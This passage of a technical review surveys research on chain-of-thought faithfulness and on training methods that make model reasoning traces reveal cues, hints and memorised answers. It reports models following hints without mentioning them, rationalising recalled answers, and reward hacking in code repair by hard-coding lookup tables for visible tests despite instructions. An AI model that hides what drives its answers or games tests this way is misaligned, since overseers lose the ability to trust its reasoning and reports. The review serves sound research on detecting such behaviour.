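Both methods teach a model to follow the reasoning it reads, even when that reasoning is wrong. This makes the answer depend on the trace, but it could also discourage the kind of correction that GPT-4 made. Neither method controls why the model writes a particular trace, so a model could still recall the answer, write an argument for it and then follow that argument.

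### Rewarding traces that predict other answers

In *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, Hase and Potts (2026) reward a trace if it helps a second model, the simulator, predict how the first model would answer a slightly altered question. The simulator sees the original question, the trace and the first model's answer. The trace counts as faithful if the prediction is right.

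In the main version, the original prompt contains a cue, such as a professor's opinion, and the altered prompt leaves it out. The model may follow the professor or not, but its trace should make clear when the cue changed the answer and shouldn't claim an influence that the cue didn't have.

When a trace misleads the simulator, an untrained copy of the model rewrites it to state the cue's influence, with up to ten attempts. The model in training then learns from pairs of faithful and unfaithful traces through the loss

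L = −R · log p(faithful trace and answer) − 0.4 · R · log(1 − p(unfaithful trace and answer))

The first term makes the faithful response more likely and the second makes the unfaithful one less likely. A tiny constant inside the second logarithm prevents errors. R is a weight, set to 5 when the trace makes the difference between a right and a wrong prediction. This usually happens when the cue has changed the answer, so a large weight can also teach the model to follow cues more often. Hase and Potts chose 5 because it kept the rate of cue-following roughly constant in large models.

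They tested gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, on four sets of two-option questions about logic, ethics and law. They scored the simulator with the G-mean. This multiplies the share of influenced answers it detects by the share of uninfluenced answers it doesn't flag, then takes the square root, so a simulator that never reports influence scores zero. With cues used in training, the G-mean rose by 31 to 48 points. On the logic questions, the simulator detected 87% of influenced answers, up from 12%, with false alarms below 3%.

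One question asked whether it was wrong for a woman to eat a doughnut her husband was saving, and the user added that they thought it wasn't. Before training, the model agreed with the user, and nothing in its trace showed that this opinion had changed its answer. After training, it argued that most people would find the act unacceptable, wrote that it would adjust its response to the user's view, and gave the same answer as before.

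Results were much weaker when a language model wrote the altered questions, for example by asking about the least of something instead of the most. On two of the four question sets, the trace's contribution to the simulator's accuracy rose from 1.5 points to 2.4 and 3.0. On the other two, the simulator did better only because the model's answers became easier to predict without the trace. A general-knowledge set showed no gain. For cues against an option, such as a code comment marking it as incorrect, the G-mean rose only from 53% to 57%, even though the model had trained on the same cues.

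Hase and Potts suggest that a model may be unable to select what to explain if it can't predict how the question will change. In a further experiment, they left the cue out of the original prompt and added it to the altered one. The model began describing how it would respond to cues that weren't in the original prompt, and it had to predict which one would be added.

Their reward makes traces more informative about what drives an answer, but it doesn't make the answer depend on the trace. In the doughnut example, the user's opinion could still have determined the answer before the model wrote the trace.

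### Three conditions for a faithful trace

Jia, Benton and Easley (2026), in *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, treat reasoning as a route from the prompt P through the trace C (for chain of thought) to the answer A. They want relevant information to pass through the trace instead of going directly from prompt to answer, and set three conditions.

The first is sufficiency, which means that the trace settles the answer:

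H(A | C) is low

H is entropy, which here measures uncertainty about the answer once the trace is known. A trace containing only "let's consider each option carefully" leaves H high.

Completeness means that the prompt adds almost nothing once the trace is known:

I(P; A | C) ≈ 0

I is mutual information, here the amount by which knowing the prompt would reduce uncertainty about the answer once the trace is known. If a professor's hint in the prompt changes the answer but leaves no sign in the trace, the prompt still provides information about the answer that the trace lacks, so the trace is incomplete.

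The last condition, necessity, is that the answer depends causally on the trace, so changing the trace can change the answer. Nobody can establish this from the text alone.

A trace can meet all three conditions and still leave out what influenced it. For example, the note "I think it's 9" led the model to add three to six, but the trace never mentions the note. The trace still determines the answer, the prompt has little further effect on the answer, and correcting that mistake in the trace would change the answer to 18.

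### A measure that ranked two models the wrong way round

To measure these conditions, Jia and colleagues estimate H(A | C) with a separate reference model. For completeness and necessity, they interfere with attention, the mechanism that lets a model use earlier tokens when it processes a later one. They block the answer's access to either the prompt or the trace, and compare the resulting probabilities with the normal ones:

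KL-DE = KL(p(A | P, C) ‖ p(A | C))

KL-Nec = KL(p(A | P, C) ‖ p(A | P))

KL-DE measures the direct effect of the prompt, so it should be low. KL-Nec measures how much the answer changes without the trace, so it should be high.

They also measure how sensitive the answer is to each token t by calculating g_t, the size of the change in the answer's loss per tiny change in the token's internal representation. Grad-DE is the prompt's share of the total g_t, and Grad-Nec is the trace's share.

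To check the measures, they compared Qwen3-8B with a 14-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, on science questions where a hint had changed the model's answer. Four language models judged whether each trace acknowledged the hint's influence. Qwen's traces did so in 89.4% of cases and the DeepSeek model's in 54.3%. Qwen also scored better on the entropy and gradient measures, but the DeepSeek model scored better on KL-Nec.

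Jia and colleagues attribute this to an unidentified bias in KL-Nec. One possible explanation is that the model can reach the same answer either through its trace or directly from the hint. Suppose a model openly follows a hint in its trace and gives the hinted option a probability of 95%. If the trace is removed but the hint stays visible, the model might still give that option 90%, and KL-Nec would be only about 0.02. If the probability fell to 40% instead, KL-Nec would be about 0.70. The model may have used its trace just as much in the first case, but it could also get the answer directly from the hint.

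KL-Nec may also be less wrong than it looks, because the judges assessed whether the trace admitted following the hint, while KL-Nec is meant to measure whether the answer needed the trace. One model's traces can admit following the hint more often than another's even if its answers depend less on the reasoning. With only two models to rank, a useless measure would get the order right half the time, so the other measures' agreement with the judges is weak evidence for them.

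KL-DE has a separate problem when a model is almost certain of its answer, as models often are after reinforcement learning, because it then varies with the small uncertainty that remains. Jia and colleagues therefore rely mainly on the gradient measures, but the formula for these does not adjust for length. If every token mattered equally, a trace four times as long as the prompt would have four times the prompt's share, so a model could improve its score just by writing more.

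### Four ways to change the update

Jia and colleagues then changed how GRPO updates the model. The model still writes rollouts and receives rewards as usual. An update first recalculates the probabilities of the tokens in each rollout (the forward pass), then works backwards to find how each weight should change (the backward pass). The four methods alter this process at different points.

During the forward pass, the update mask stops answer tokens from attending to the prompt, so the model must learn to predict the answer from the trace positions. Answer tokens can attend to the prompt again when the model generates its next rollouts.

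The gradient mask stops the learning signal from travelling back along the masked connections, so training can't directly strengthen them. The forward pass still uses those connections.

CoT Gradient also keeps the forward pass unchanged, but only positions in the trace contribute directly to weight updates. A successful answer can still influence learning because its training signal passes back through attention to the trace.

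FACT (Faithfulness-Adversarial CoT Training) slightly distorts the model's internal representation of the prompt, using the distortion that should raise the loss most, and trains the model to keep the loss low despite it. This makes shortcuts that depend on precise details of the prompt less reliable.

Both masks need a slower form of attention whose overhead grows with the square of the text's length. They also block only the direct connection. Trace tokens can still attend to the prompt, so their internal representations may carry information missing from the written words. A model could therefore follow a hint through the trace positions without writing it down.

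### A hint that is usually right

In the first experiment, a 1-billion-parameter model solved multiplication and division problems. Each prompt included a professor's guess, which was right 75% of the time, and the model earned a reward for a correct answer. A model that would get fewer than 75% of the problems right by itself therefore scores higher by copying the guess.

Ordinary GRPO led to this shortcut. The model followed wrong hints more and more often, but its reasoning traces rarely contained the hinted number. Overall accuracy levelled off near 75%, and the score did not show whether the model was calculating or copying.

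All four methods made the hinted number appear in the trace much more often. With CoT Gradient, the model was also much more accurate when the hint was wrong, so it seems to have relied on the hint less.

Checking whether the number appears in the trace is a lenient test of whether the model is open about using the hint, because a trace can pass without mentioning the professor. A model that does the sum properly will write the same number if the hint is right, and a model given a wrong hint might fudge a calculation to reach it, as in "six plus three is 9".

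Jia and colleagues therefore changed the hinted number in either the trace or the prompt, and measured how far the answer's probabilities moved. They combined the two effects into one score:

(KL_trace − KL_prompt) / (KL_trace + KL_prompt)

If changing the trace moves the probabilities by 0.6 nats and changing the prompt moves them by 0.2, the score is +0.5. The score became increasingly negative under ordinary training, so the prompt mattered more than the trace. It stayed near or above zero with CoT Gradient and both masks, and FACT's results were less consistent. The score is better evidence than the mention rate because it shows that the number in the trace affected the answer.

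### Hard-coded answers in code repair

The second experiment gave models with 4 and 12 billion parameters a faulty program and a few visible tests, and rewarded them for passing those tests. A model could repair the program or write a lookup table that returns the expected output for each test input but fails on any other input.

Every method led to this shortcut. The 4-billion-parameter model's pass rate soon approached 100% on visible tests but levelled off at about 32% on hidden tests, while lookup tables became more common. In one example, the prompt told the model not to hard-code the test inputs, but the model hard-coded them anyway under all the methods shown.

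After ordinary training, the model wrote about generic problems such as empty input in its reasoning trace, then produced a lookup table it had never mentioned. CoT Gradient, the update mask and FACT made the table appear in the trace much more often. The gradient mask didn't, although it had helped in arithmetic.

| Training method | Hinted number in arithmetic traces | Lookup table in code traces |
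|---|---|---|
| Ordinary GRPO | Seldom | Almost never |
| Update mask | Much more often | Much more often |
| Gradient mask | Much more often | Almost never |
| CoT Gradient | Much more often | Much more often, and most consistently |
| FACT | Much more often | Much more often |

The larger model followed the same pattern on code, and a language model that judged the traces also rated CoT Gradient the most transparent. But a trace can show a shortcut without labelling it as one. In the examples that Jia and colleagues print, the traces introduce the lookup table as a "corrected version" of the program. A reader who knows code would recognise the shortcut, but would also see the table in the final answer.

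### Avoiding a shortcut and admitting it

CoT Gradient seems to have reduced the use of wrong hints in arithmetic, but in code repair it only made the shortcut easier to see. Turpin, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Models to Verbalize Reward Hacking in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, aim only to make models admit when they use a shortcut, not to make them use it less.

Verbalisation fine-tuning (VFT) comes before reinforcement learning. It uses questions on which a cue changes the answer of the model being trained, but the model's written reasoning omits the cue's influence. Claude Sonnet 4 edits the reasoning that model wrote without the cue to add an explanation that the cue has changed the conclusion. The original model then trains on the edited version.

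One of VFT's two cues resembles HIPPO's hint, except that it makes the model begin with a wrong answer. VFT teaches the model to write that this answer is influencing its reasoning.

Turpin and colleagues next trained Llama 3.1 8B with a deliberately faulty reward that favoured the wrong answer indicated by a cue. They compared three kinds of prior training, which were VFT, bias-augmented consistency training (BCT), which teaches a model to ignore cues, and none. The table covers five cues that were absent from VFT and BCT but present during reinforcement learning. An undetected shortcut is an answer that follows the cue with no acknowledgement of this in the trace.

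| Preparation | Undetected shortcuts before RL | Undetected shortcuts after RL | Cue-following answers that admit it after RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9% | 88% | 11% |
| BCT | 2.5% | 99% | 1% |
| VFT | 6% | 6% | 94% |

All three models ended up following the cues almost every time. BCT worked best before reinforcement learning, but the faulty reward then taught the model to use the cues, and it almost never mentioned them. The VFT model also took the shortcut, but it nearly always disclosed this.

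VFT alone raised the admission rate only from 8% to 43%, and the rest of the increase came from reinforcement learning. This makes sense because a trace that includes an admission that the model will follow the cue usually ends in the rewarded answer, so training reinforces the admission too.

The 94% partly reflects a habit of mentioning cues. By the end of training, the model followed and mentioned cues so regularly that the final results can't show whether it would stay silent about a cue that had no effect. Earlier, its reports distinguished influenced from uninfluenced answers with a balanced accuracy of up to 77%, but this later fell to 57% (guessing gives 50%). The admissions also became less useful, because the model often mentioned the hint without explaining what it would have answered otherwise.

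Hase and Potts found that VFT raised the G-mean by 5 points on general-knowledge questions, while their own method raised it by 27. Their reward penalises false claims of influence as well as omissions, which may explain part of the difference.

### Why a memorised answer is harder to block

In all these experiments with cues and visible tests, the shortcut was in the prompt, so researchers could remove it, change it or stop the answer from attending to it. A memorised answer is in the model's weights, and the question itself triggers it.

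Blocking the connection from prompt to answer doesn't erase that memory. With the update mask, the trace tokens can still attend to the case of the coughing girl and trigger the memory of Regan-Lowe medium. The model can write the name in the trace or carry it forward internally, then use it in the answer. A trace that restates the case may trigger the memory by itself. Lin and colleagues' logit lens results fit this possibility, since the correct answer was already probable in shallow layers throughout the reasoning.

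CoT Gradient concentrates learning on the trace, so it could even teach the model to recall memorised answers there. Suppose the model remembers Regan-Lowe, writes a false diagnosis to justify it, and then copies the name into its answer. The reasoning is a rationalisation, but it still meets all three of Jia and colleagues' conditions: the trace determines the answer, the prompt adds nothing further, and changing the name in the trace would change the answer.

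SCOTT and FRODO target memorised answers more directly by training a model to give a different answer to a familiar question when the reasoning supports it. But larger student models trained with SCOTT were more accurate and depended less on their explanations. Wang and colleagues think larger models are better at answering without the explanation, presumably because they store more knowledge.

It is also harder to teach a model to admit that it used a memory than to admit that it used a cue. VFT compares answers with and without a cue, but a trainer can't ask the same model to answer without its memory. A trainer who knows what the model has seen could compare it with a second copy that never trained on the answer. Otherwise, the trainer could alter the question, for example by changing £12 to £14 so that the answer becomes 21. A model that still answers 18 is probably recalling the original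 answer, but one that answers 21 may have worked it out only because it didn't recognise the new version.

Researchers can also intervene on a model's weights. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes a method called FUR, which makes a model unlearn key steps of its reasoning and checks whether its prediction changes. In tests on four models and five sets of multiple-choice questions, unlearning such steps changed predictions. This suggests that the model was using those steps, although the survey presents it as evidence of unfaithful reasoning.

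The same idea could help distinguish a model that derives its answer from one that recalls it. If a model works out that the girl has whooping cough and then uses the fact that *Bordetella pertussis* grows on Regan-Lowe medium, unlearning that fact should change its answer, whereas a model that has memorised option D should still choose D. Unlearning can also damage related knowledge, so researchers would need to check that the memorised answer didn't disappear along with the fact.

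## Do the gains carry over to new problems?

A model trained on mathematics may improve at other subjects or at harder problems of the kind it practised. Its reasoning trace may also reveal more often when it uses a shortcut that was absent from training, such as a wrong answer in the prompt. Researchers can measure the first two gains by accuracy, but for the third they also have to check whether the trace shows what influenced the answer.

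### HIPPO outside mathematics

Lin and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on about 5,000 mathematics questions whose answers it had already memorised. They compared HIPPO with ordinary reinforcement learning and with three other methods that reward good reasoning. In one, a judge scores each trace separately. Pref-GRPO compares ordinary rollouts with each other, and SP3F does the same but also shows the judge a reference solution.

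In the table, DeepScaleR, MATH-500 and CARP-EN test mathematics. TheoremQA asks questions that require a theorem, and MMLU-Pro covers many academic subjects.

| Training | DeepScaleR | MATH-500 | CARP-EN | TheoremQA | MMLU-Pro | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.1% | 12.1% | 41.9% | 28.3% | 33.0% | 25.1% |
| Fine-tuning on answers | 38.8% | 67.2% | 55.6% | 39.6% | 53.0% | 50.8% |
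| Then ordinary RL | 45.2% | 68.2% | 58.7% | 42.4% | 55.4% | 54.0% |
| Then single-trace scores | 45.5% | 66.2% | 56.1% | 40.1% | 56.0% | 52.8% |
| Then Pref-GRPO | 42.2% | 68.3% | 58.9% | 40.7% | 56.8% | 53.4% |
| Then SP3F | 46.0% | 68.0% | 54.1% | 38.2% | 56.1% | 52.5% |
| Then HIPPO | 46.2% | 69.3% | 59.3% | 44.1% | 58.8% | 55.5% |

HIPPO scores highest on every test. Its lead over ordinary reinforcement learning averages 0.9 points on the three mathematics tests, but is 1.7 points on TheoremQA and 3.4 on MMLU-Pro. We would expect this if ordinary training had taught the model to recall answers, since recall helps most on questions like the ones the model memorised.

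The other three methods don't use hinted traces, but they also beat ordinary reinforcement learning on MMLU-Pro, by 0.6 to 1.4 points, so part of HIPPO's gain there may come from rewarding clear reasoning in general. That wouldn't explain HIPPO's lead on TheoremQA, where the other three did worse than ordinary reinforcement learning.

It is also unclear how far beyond mathematics the MMLU-Pro gain extends. Lin and colleagues give a single MMLU-Pro score for these models, so the improvement could be in history and law, or mostly in calculation-heavy subjects such as physics and engineering.

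The HIPPO paper averages four responses per question, which reduces random variation in the scores, but it reports no repeated training runs or margins of error. Training the same model again can give quite different results. In *Does Self-Distillation Improve Reasoning?*, Adhinarta, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B with GRPO four times on each of five subjects. The standard deviation between runs was 0.7 to 5.2 points on the subject used for training and 0.4 to 2.4 points on the others. Their model and tests were different, so these figures are only a rough guide. Still, HIPPO's lead on TheoremQA could easily be due to chance, though its lead on MMLU-Pro is less likely to be.

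### An oddly low starting score

The 12.1% that Lin and colleagues report for the untrained model on MATH-500 is suspiciously low. Wang, Han and colleagues, who developed HINT, measured 50.2% for untrained Qwen2.5-7B on the same test. They also measured 46.0% on MMLU-Pro, where Lin and colleagues report 33.0%. Lin and colleagues say they used the Instruct version, which Alibaba had tuned to follow instructions and which should score at least as high.

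Fine-tuning raised the MATH-500 score from 12.1% to 67.2%, probably because the untrained model often failed to put its answer inside the required tags and fine-tuning corrected this. A model can't learn that much mathematics from 5,000 questions when most of them come with only an answer. The rise in the average from 25.1% to 55.5% is therefore very weak evidence of better reasoning, and the comparison with ordinary reinforcement learning is much more useful.

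### A medical gain that rests on few questions

Lin and colleagues trained another copy of Qwen2.5-7B on about 5,000 medical questions from MedQA. They tested it only on medicine and biology, so the results don't show whether the gains carry over to distant subjects.

| Test | Ordinary RL | HIPPO | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA | 61.2% | 61.7% | +0.5 |
| MedMCQA | 55.1% | 57.0% | +1.9 |
| MMLU-Pro Health | 57.5% | 56.8% | −0.7 |
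| MMLU-Pro Biology | 74.5% | 75.0% | +0.5 |
| GPQA Genetics | 25.0% | 32.8% | +7.8 |
| GPQA Molecular Biology | 44.8% | 48.8% | +4.0 |
| Average | 53.0% | 55.4% | +2.4 |

The average gives every test the same weight, however few questions it has. GPQA Genetics accounts for more than half of HIPPO's lead. Without it, the lead falls to 1.2 points, and without both GPQA subsets it falls to about 0.6.

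Lin and colleagues don't state how many genetics questions there are, but the scores suggest 16. Four responses to each of 16 questions would make 64 answers, and every score matches a whole number of correct answers out of 64: 14 for the untrained model (21.9%), 17 for the fine-tuned model (26.6%), 16 for ordinary reinforcement learning (25.0%) and 21 for HIPPO (32.8%).

If there are 16 questions, HIPPO's 7.8-point lead comes from five extra right answers out of 64, which could all come from just two questions. GPQA questions have four options, so a model would be expected to score 25.0% by guessing. Two models that guessed every time would differ by at least five answers about a third of the time. The genetics result is therefore very weak evidence that HIPPO improved medical reasoning.

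### A second model without the key comparison

Lin and colleagues repeated the experiment on Qwen3-4B to show that HIPPO works on more than one model. After training on mathematics with HIPPO, the model averaged 61.3% on four tests, compared with 44.9% after fine-tuning alone, and its TheoremQA score rose from 31.8% to 51.2%.

The paper reports that HIPPO also beat ordinary reinforcement learning on this model, but its tables give no scores for that baseline. This omission matters because ordinary reinforcement learning may have produced most of the improvement. On Qwen2.5-7B, it accounted for about two thirds of the gain from the fine-tuned model to HIPPO in mathematics, and about 70% in medicine.

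The medical results for Qwen3-4B are also mixed. Its score on MedMCQA, a set of medical entrance exam questions, fell from 62.2% to 49.7% after fine-tuning on answers to simulate overlap. That fine-tuning probably caused the drop, and HIPPO recovered less than a third of it, raising the score to 53.3%. HIPPO raised the model's medical average from 52.1% to 61.7%, but the MedMCQA result contradicts the claim that HIPPO consistently beats the original model.

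### Do abstract hints help in other subjects?

Wang, Han and colleagues also trained on mathematics and tested on other subjects, using ARC-Challenge (school science questions), GPQA and MMLU-Pro. HINT, which gives strategic advice when every rollout fails, averaged 2.2 points more than GRPO on these tests with Qwen2.5-7B, 2.7 more with Qwen2.5-3B and 5.1 more with Llama3.1-8B.

LUFFY, which trains on complete solutions, slightly beat GRPO on mathematics with all three models but scored 1.2 to 2.3 points lower than GRPO on the other subjects. BREAD, which reveals part of a solution, matched or slightly beat GRPO on those subjects. This pattern supports the argument that revealing solutions teaches habits that don't transfer, although the three methods differ in more than how much they reveal.

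Some of these gains may only reflect better formatting. Untrained Llama3.1-8B scored zero on all three tests. Guessing would have got about a quarter of the four-option questions right, so the model must have failed to give answers in a form the checker could read. On GPQA, Qwen2.5-3B scored 16.0% after GRPO and 20.4% after HINT, both worse than guessing. The 4.4-point difference could therefore mean that the checker could read more of the answers after HINT, rather than that the model got better at science. On MMLU-Pro, the same model scored slightly lower with HINT than with GRPO.

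### Harder logic puzzles

RLCSD provides better evidence of transfer to harder problems. Pan, Tao and colleagues trained it on Knights and Knaves puzzles with four to eight characters and tested it on new puzzles with up to eleven. Each character is either a liar or a truth-teller, so eight characters allow 256 answers and eleven allow 2,048, and a guess is very unlikely to be right.

The scores for the larger puzzles are averages over three sets of 100, with nine, ten and eleven characters.

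| Model | 4–8 characters: GRPO | 4–8: RLCSD | 9–11 characters: GRPO | 9–11: RLCSD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 67.4% | 71.8% | 48.3% | 56.7% |
| Qwen3-4B | 75.4% | 77.6% | 59.0% | 65.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 76.8% | 78.2% | 62.3% | 66.3% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 73.8% | 75.4% | 57.0% | 63.0% |

RLCSD's lead over GRPO averages 2.4 points on puzzles of the sizes used in training and 6.1 points on larger ones. RLCSD was ahead in all twelve comparisons on the larger puzzles, which covered four models at three sizes. A five-point lead on a single set of 100 puzzles could easily be luck, but such a consistent lead is hard to dismiss, even though the comparisons are less independent because the models share the same puzzles.

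It is less clear that the contrast between right and wrong solutions causes the improvement. Removing the contrast from RLCSD on Qwen3-4B lowered the scores on the larger puzzles by 5 to 10 points. But when Pan, Tao and colleagues added it to two other self-distillation methods, five of the six scores on larger puzzles didn't change, and the sixth rose by three points. The contrast may help only when combined with other parts of RLCSD.

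The larger puzzles also have the same rules as the training puzzles. They show that a model can extend a skill to longer problems, which is useful, but they don't test whether it reasons better about anything else.

### When self-distillation doesn't transfer

Other forms of self-distillation transferred much worse in tests by Adhinarta and colleagues. They studied SDPO, in which the teacher sees a successful rollout and, for code, any error messages. SDPO's developers had reported a large advantage over GRPO on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems. The developers had trained and evaluated on the same problems, using half of each problem's tests for training and all of them for evaluation.

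Adhinarta and colleagues kept half of the problems out of training. The table shows the change in accuracy after 200 training steps, in percentage points, averaged over four runs.

| Model | SDPO: old problems, new tests | SDPO: new problems | GRPO: new problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | +18.4 | −2.5 | +3.7 |
| Qwen3-14B | +17.2 | −0.5 | +4.9 |
| Olmo-3-7B-Instruct | +16.7 | −9.9 | +2.6 |

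The first column shows why new tests on old problems are a poor check of transfer. A correct program will usually pass any test for its problem, so a model that has memorised a correct program will usually pass the new tests too. SDPO also produced fewer distinct solutions to each training problem than GRPO did, which Adhinarta and colleagues interpret as a sign of memorisation.

They found a similar pattern in science. After training on chemistry, Qwen3-8B's chemistry accuracy rose from 41.3% to 77.7% with SDPO and to 68.9% with GRPO. But its accuracy on materials science fell from 59.0% to 36.0% with SDPO, while it rose to 62.3% with GRPO. Depending on which of the four sciences the model was trained on, SDPO lowered average accuracy in the other subjects by 7.1 to 16.6 points, and GRPO raised it by 0.9 to 1.6. When the model was trained on using software tools instead, SDPO did slightly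 better than GRPO on the other subjects.

They also tested OPSD, the basic form of self-distillation with a reference solution. Qwen3-8B averaged 63.1% on competition mathematics before training. After training, it averaged 65.0% when the teacher had the right solution, 65.1% when the teacher had the solution to a different problem, and 65.3% when the teacher had none. These results agree with the earlier audits, which found that much of the benefit came from a teacher in thinking mode.

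To explain the poor transfer, Adhinarta and colleagues compared the direction of each method's update with the direction that would raise rewards on held-out problems. They used cosine similarity, which is 1 for the same direction and −1 for opposite directions. On coding with Qwen3-8B, the similarity was +0.12 for GRPO and −0.17 for SDPO, which fits the results on new problems.

But this measure doesn't reliably predict the effect of a full training run. On mathematics, OPSD with a thinking teacher and the right solution had a similarity of −0.16, yet it raised the same model's accuracy in non-thinking mode from 19.3% to 33.1%. Similarity describes one very small step from the original model, and training takes many steps.

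Adhinarta and colleagues left out RLCSD because it keeps the GRPO reward and uses the teacher only to adjust that reward, so their results don't refute its gains on larger puzzles. Their results show that a method can look excellent on familiar problems and still make a model worse on others.

### Wrong hints that were absent from training

Jia and colleagues tested whether the gains carry over to a new shortcut. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on DAPO-Math, about 17,000 mathematics problems, with no hints in the prompts, then added wrong answers as hints to 1,000 validation problems. They compared ordinary reinforcement learning with CoT Gradient, which lets only the trace positions contribute directly to weight updates. The two attention masks needed too much compute to run on this model.

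The model trained with CoT Gradient matched the ordinarily trained model on problems without hints, and the two followed wrong hints about equally often.

However, ordinary training and CoT Gradient produced quite different traces. As ordinary training went on, the model became less likely to mention the hints it followed. With CoT Gradient, the hinted number appeared in about 90% of the traces that led to a hinted answer, and the share that openly acknowledged the hint stayed stable. The gradient and entropy measures also suggested that the answer depended more on the trace.

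As in the arithmetic experiment, checking for the hinted number is a lenient test of whether a model is open about using the hint, because a model that follows the hint gives that number as its final answer anyway. How often the model openly acknowledges the hint is a better measure.

This is still the most relevant transfer result for rationalisation, because training never exposed the model to the shortcut used in the test. However, Jia and colleagues tested only one model and one kind of hint. Turpin and colleagues' verbalisation fine-tuning also carried over to cues that weren't used in training.

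Neither experiment shows what happens with memorised answers. A model may learn to write down a number it sees in the prompt and still not mention that it remembers the question.

### Why higher accuracy doesn't prove less rationalisation

A model can't recall the answer to a question it has never seen, so its accuracy on new questions is weak evidence of how it treats familiar ones. It might reason carefully about an unfamiliar infection, but recall that the answer to a familiar question about a coughing girl is D and make up a diagnosis to match.

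Suppose that a model recalls 60% of its memorised answers after either ordinary training or HIPPO, but that HIPPO's judge also trains it to write fuller working, which helps on new questions. The HIPPO model would then be more accurate on new questions, but it would rationalise as often as the ordinarily trained one.

In Jia and colleagues' DAPO-Math experiment, CoT Gradient left accuracy unchanged but made the influence of wrong hints easier to see. The method would have seemed to have no effect if they had reported only accuracy.

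The gains on TheoremQA and MMLU-Pro somewhat support Lin and colleagues' account, since a model rewarded for deriving answers should get better at derivation everywhere. But other explanations predict the same gains. The model may learn from the judge to check its work or explain each step, whether or not it remembers the answer.

HIPPO also learns from groups in which all eight answers are right, while ordinary GRPO learns nothing from them. This extra signal alone might raise accuracy. But Pref-GRPO also learns from these groups and still scored lower than ordinary reinforcement learning, so the extra signal probably isn't the whole explanation. A better control would keep HIPPO's judge and reward but replace the hinted traces with ordinary traces saved from the start of training. If accuracy stayed the same, the hints would not be responsible for the gain.

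Another control would be to run HIPPO on a model that had not memorised the answers. If HIPPO works by discouraging recall, it should help this model much less. If it helps just as much, it probably improves reasoning in general.

### A test that separates the two

Researchers could also measure recall and problem-solving separately by training one copy of the model to memorise wrong answers to some questions, as in the comparison of hints with memories suggested earlier. A second copy would get the same training without the wrong answers. Both copies would also learn the right answers to the questions used in reinforcement learning. The questions with wrong answers would be left out of reinforcement learning, because the reward would otherwise teach the model to abandon those answers. Researchers would measure problem-solving on other questions that appear in none of the training.

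Suppose that after ordinary reinforcement learning the model gives the planted wrong answer 50% of the time, and the copy without false memories gives it 5% of the time. Memory then accounts for 45 percentage points. If HIPPO reduces this to 15 points but accuracy on unseen questions stays the same, the model recalls less but is no better at solving problems. If accuracy on unseen questions rises while memory still accounts for 45 points, the model has become better at solving problems but relies on memory as much as before.

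Training could change both a model's problem-solving ability and its susceptibility to false memories, and a better problem-solver may also be quicker to reject a false memory. Researchers should therefore compare the effect of false memories after each kind of training, using only questions that copies without those memories solve equally often after either kind.

A model can recall a planted answer without rationalising it, so the researchers would also need to examine the traces that end in that answer. A model that writes "I remember the answer as 9" is open about the recall. If it instead argues for 9, the researchers could correct the faulty step and see whether the answer changes to 18. Even if it does, the memory may have caused the faulty step.

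If the copy without false memories makes the same faulty step just as often, the step is probably an ordinary mistake. If the step appears mainly in the copy with the false memory, the model is probably adjusting its reasoning to reach the memorised answer. Comparing how often this happens after HIPPO and after ordinary reinforcement learning, over several training runs of each, would measure rationalisation much more directly than the accuracy scores above.
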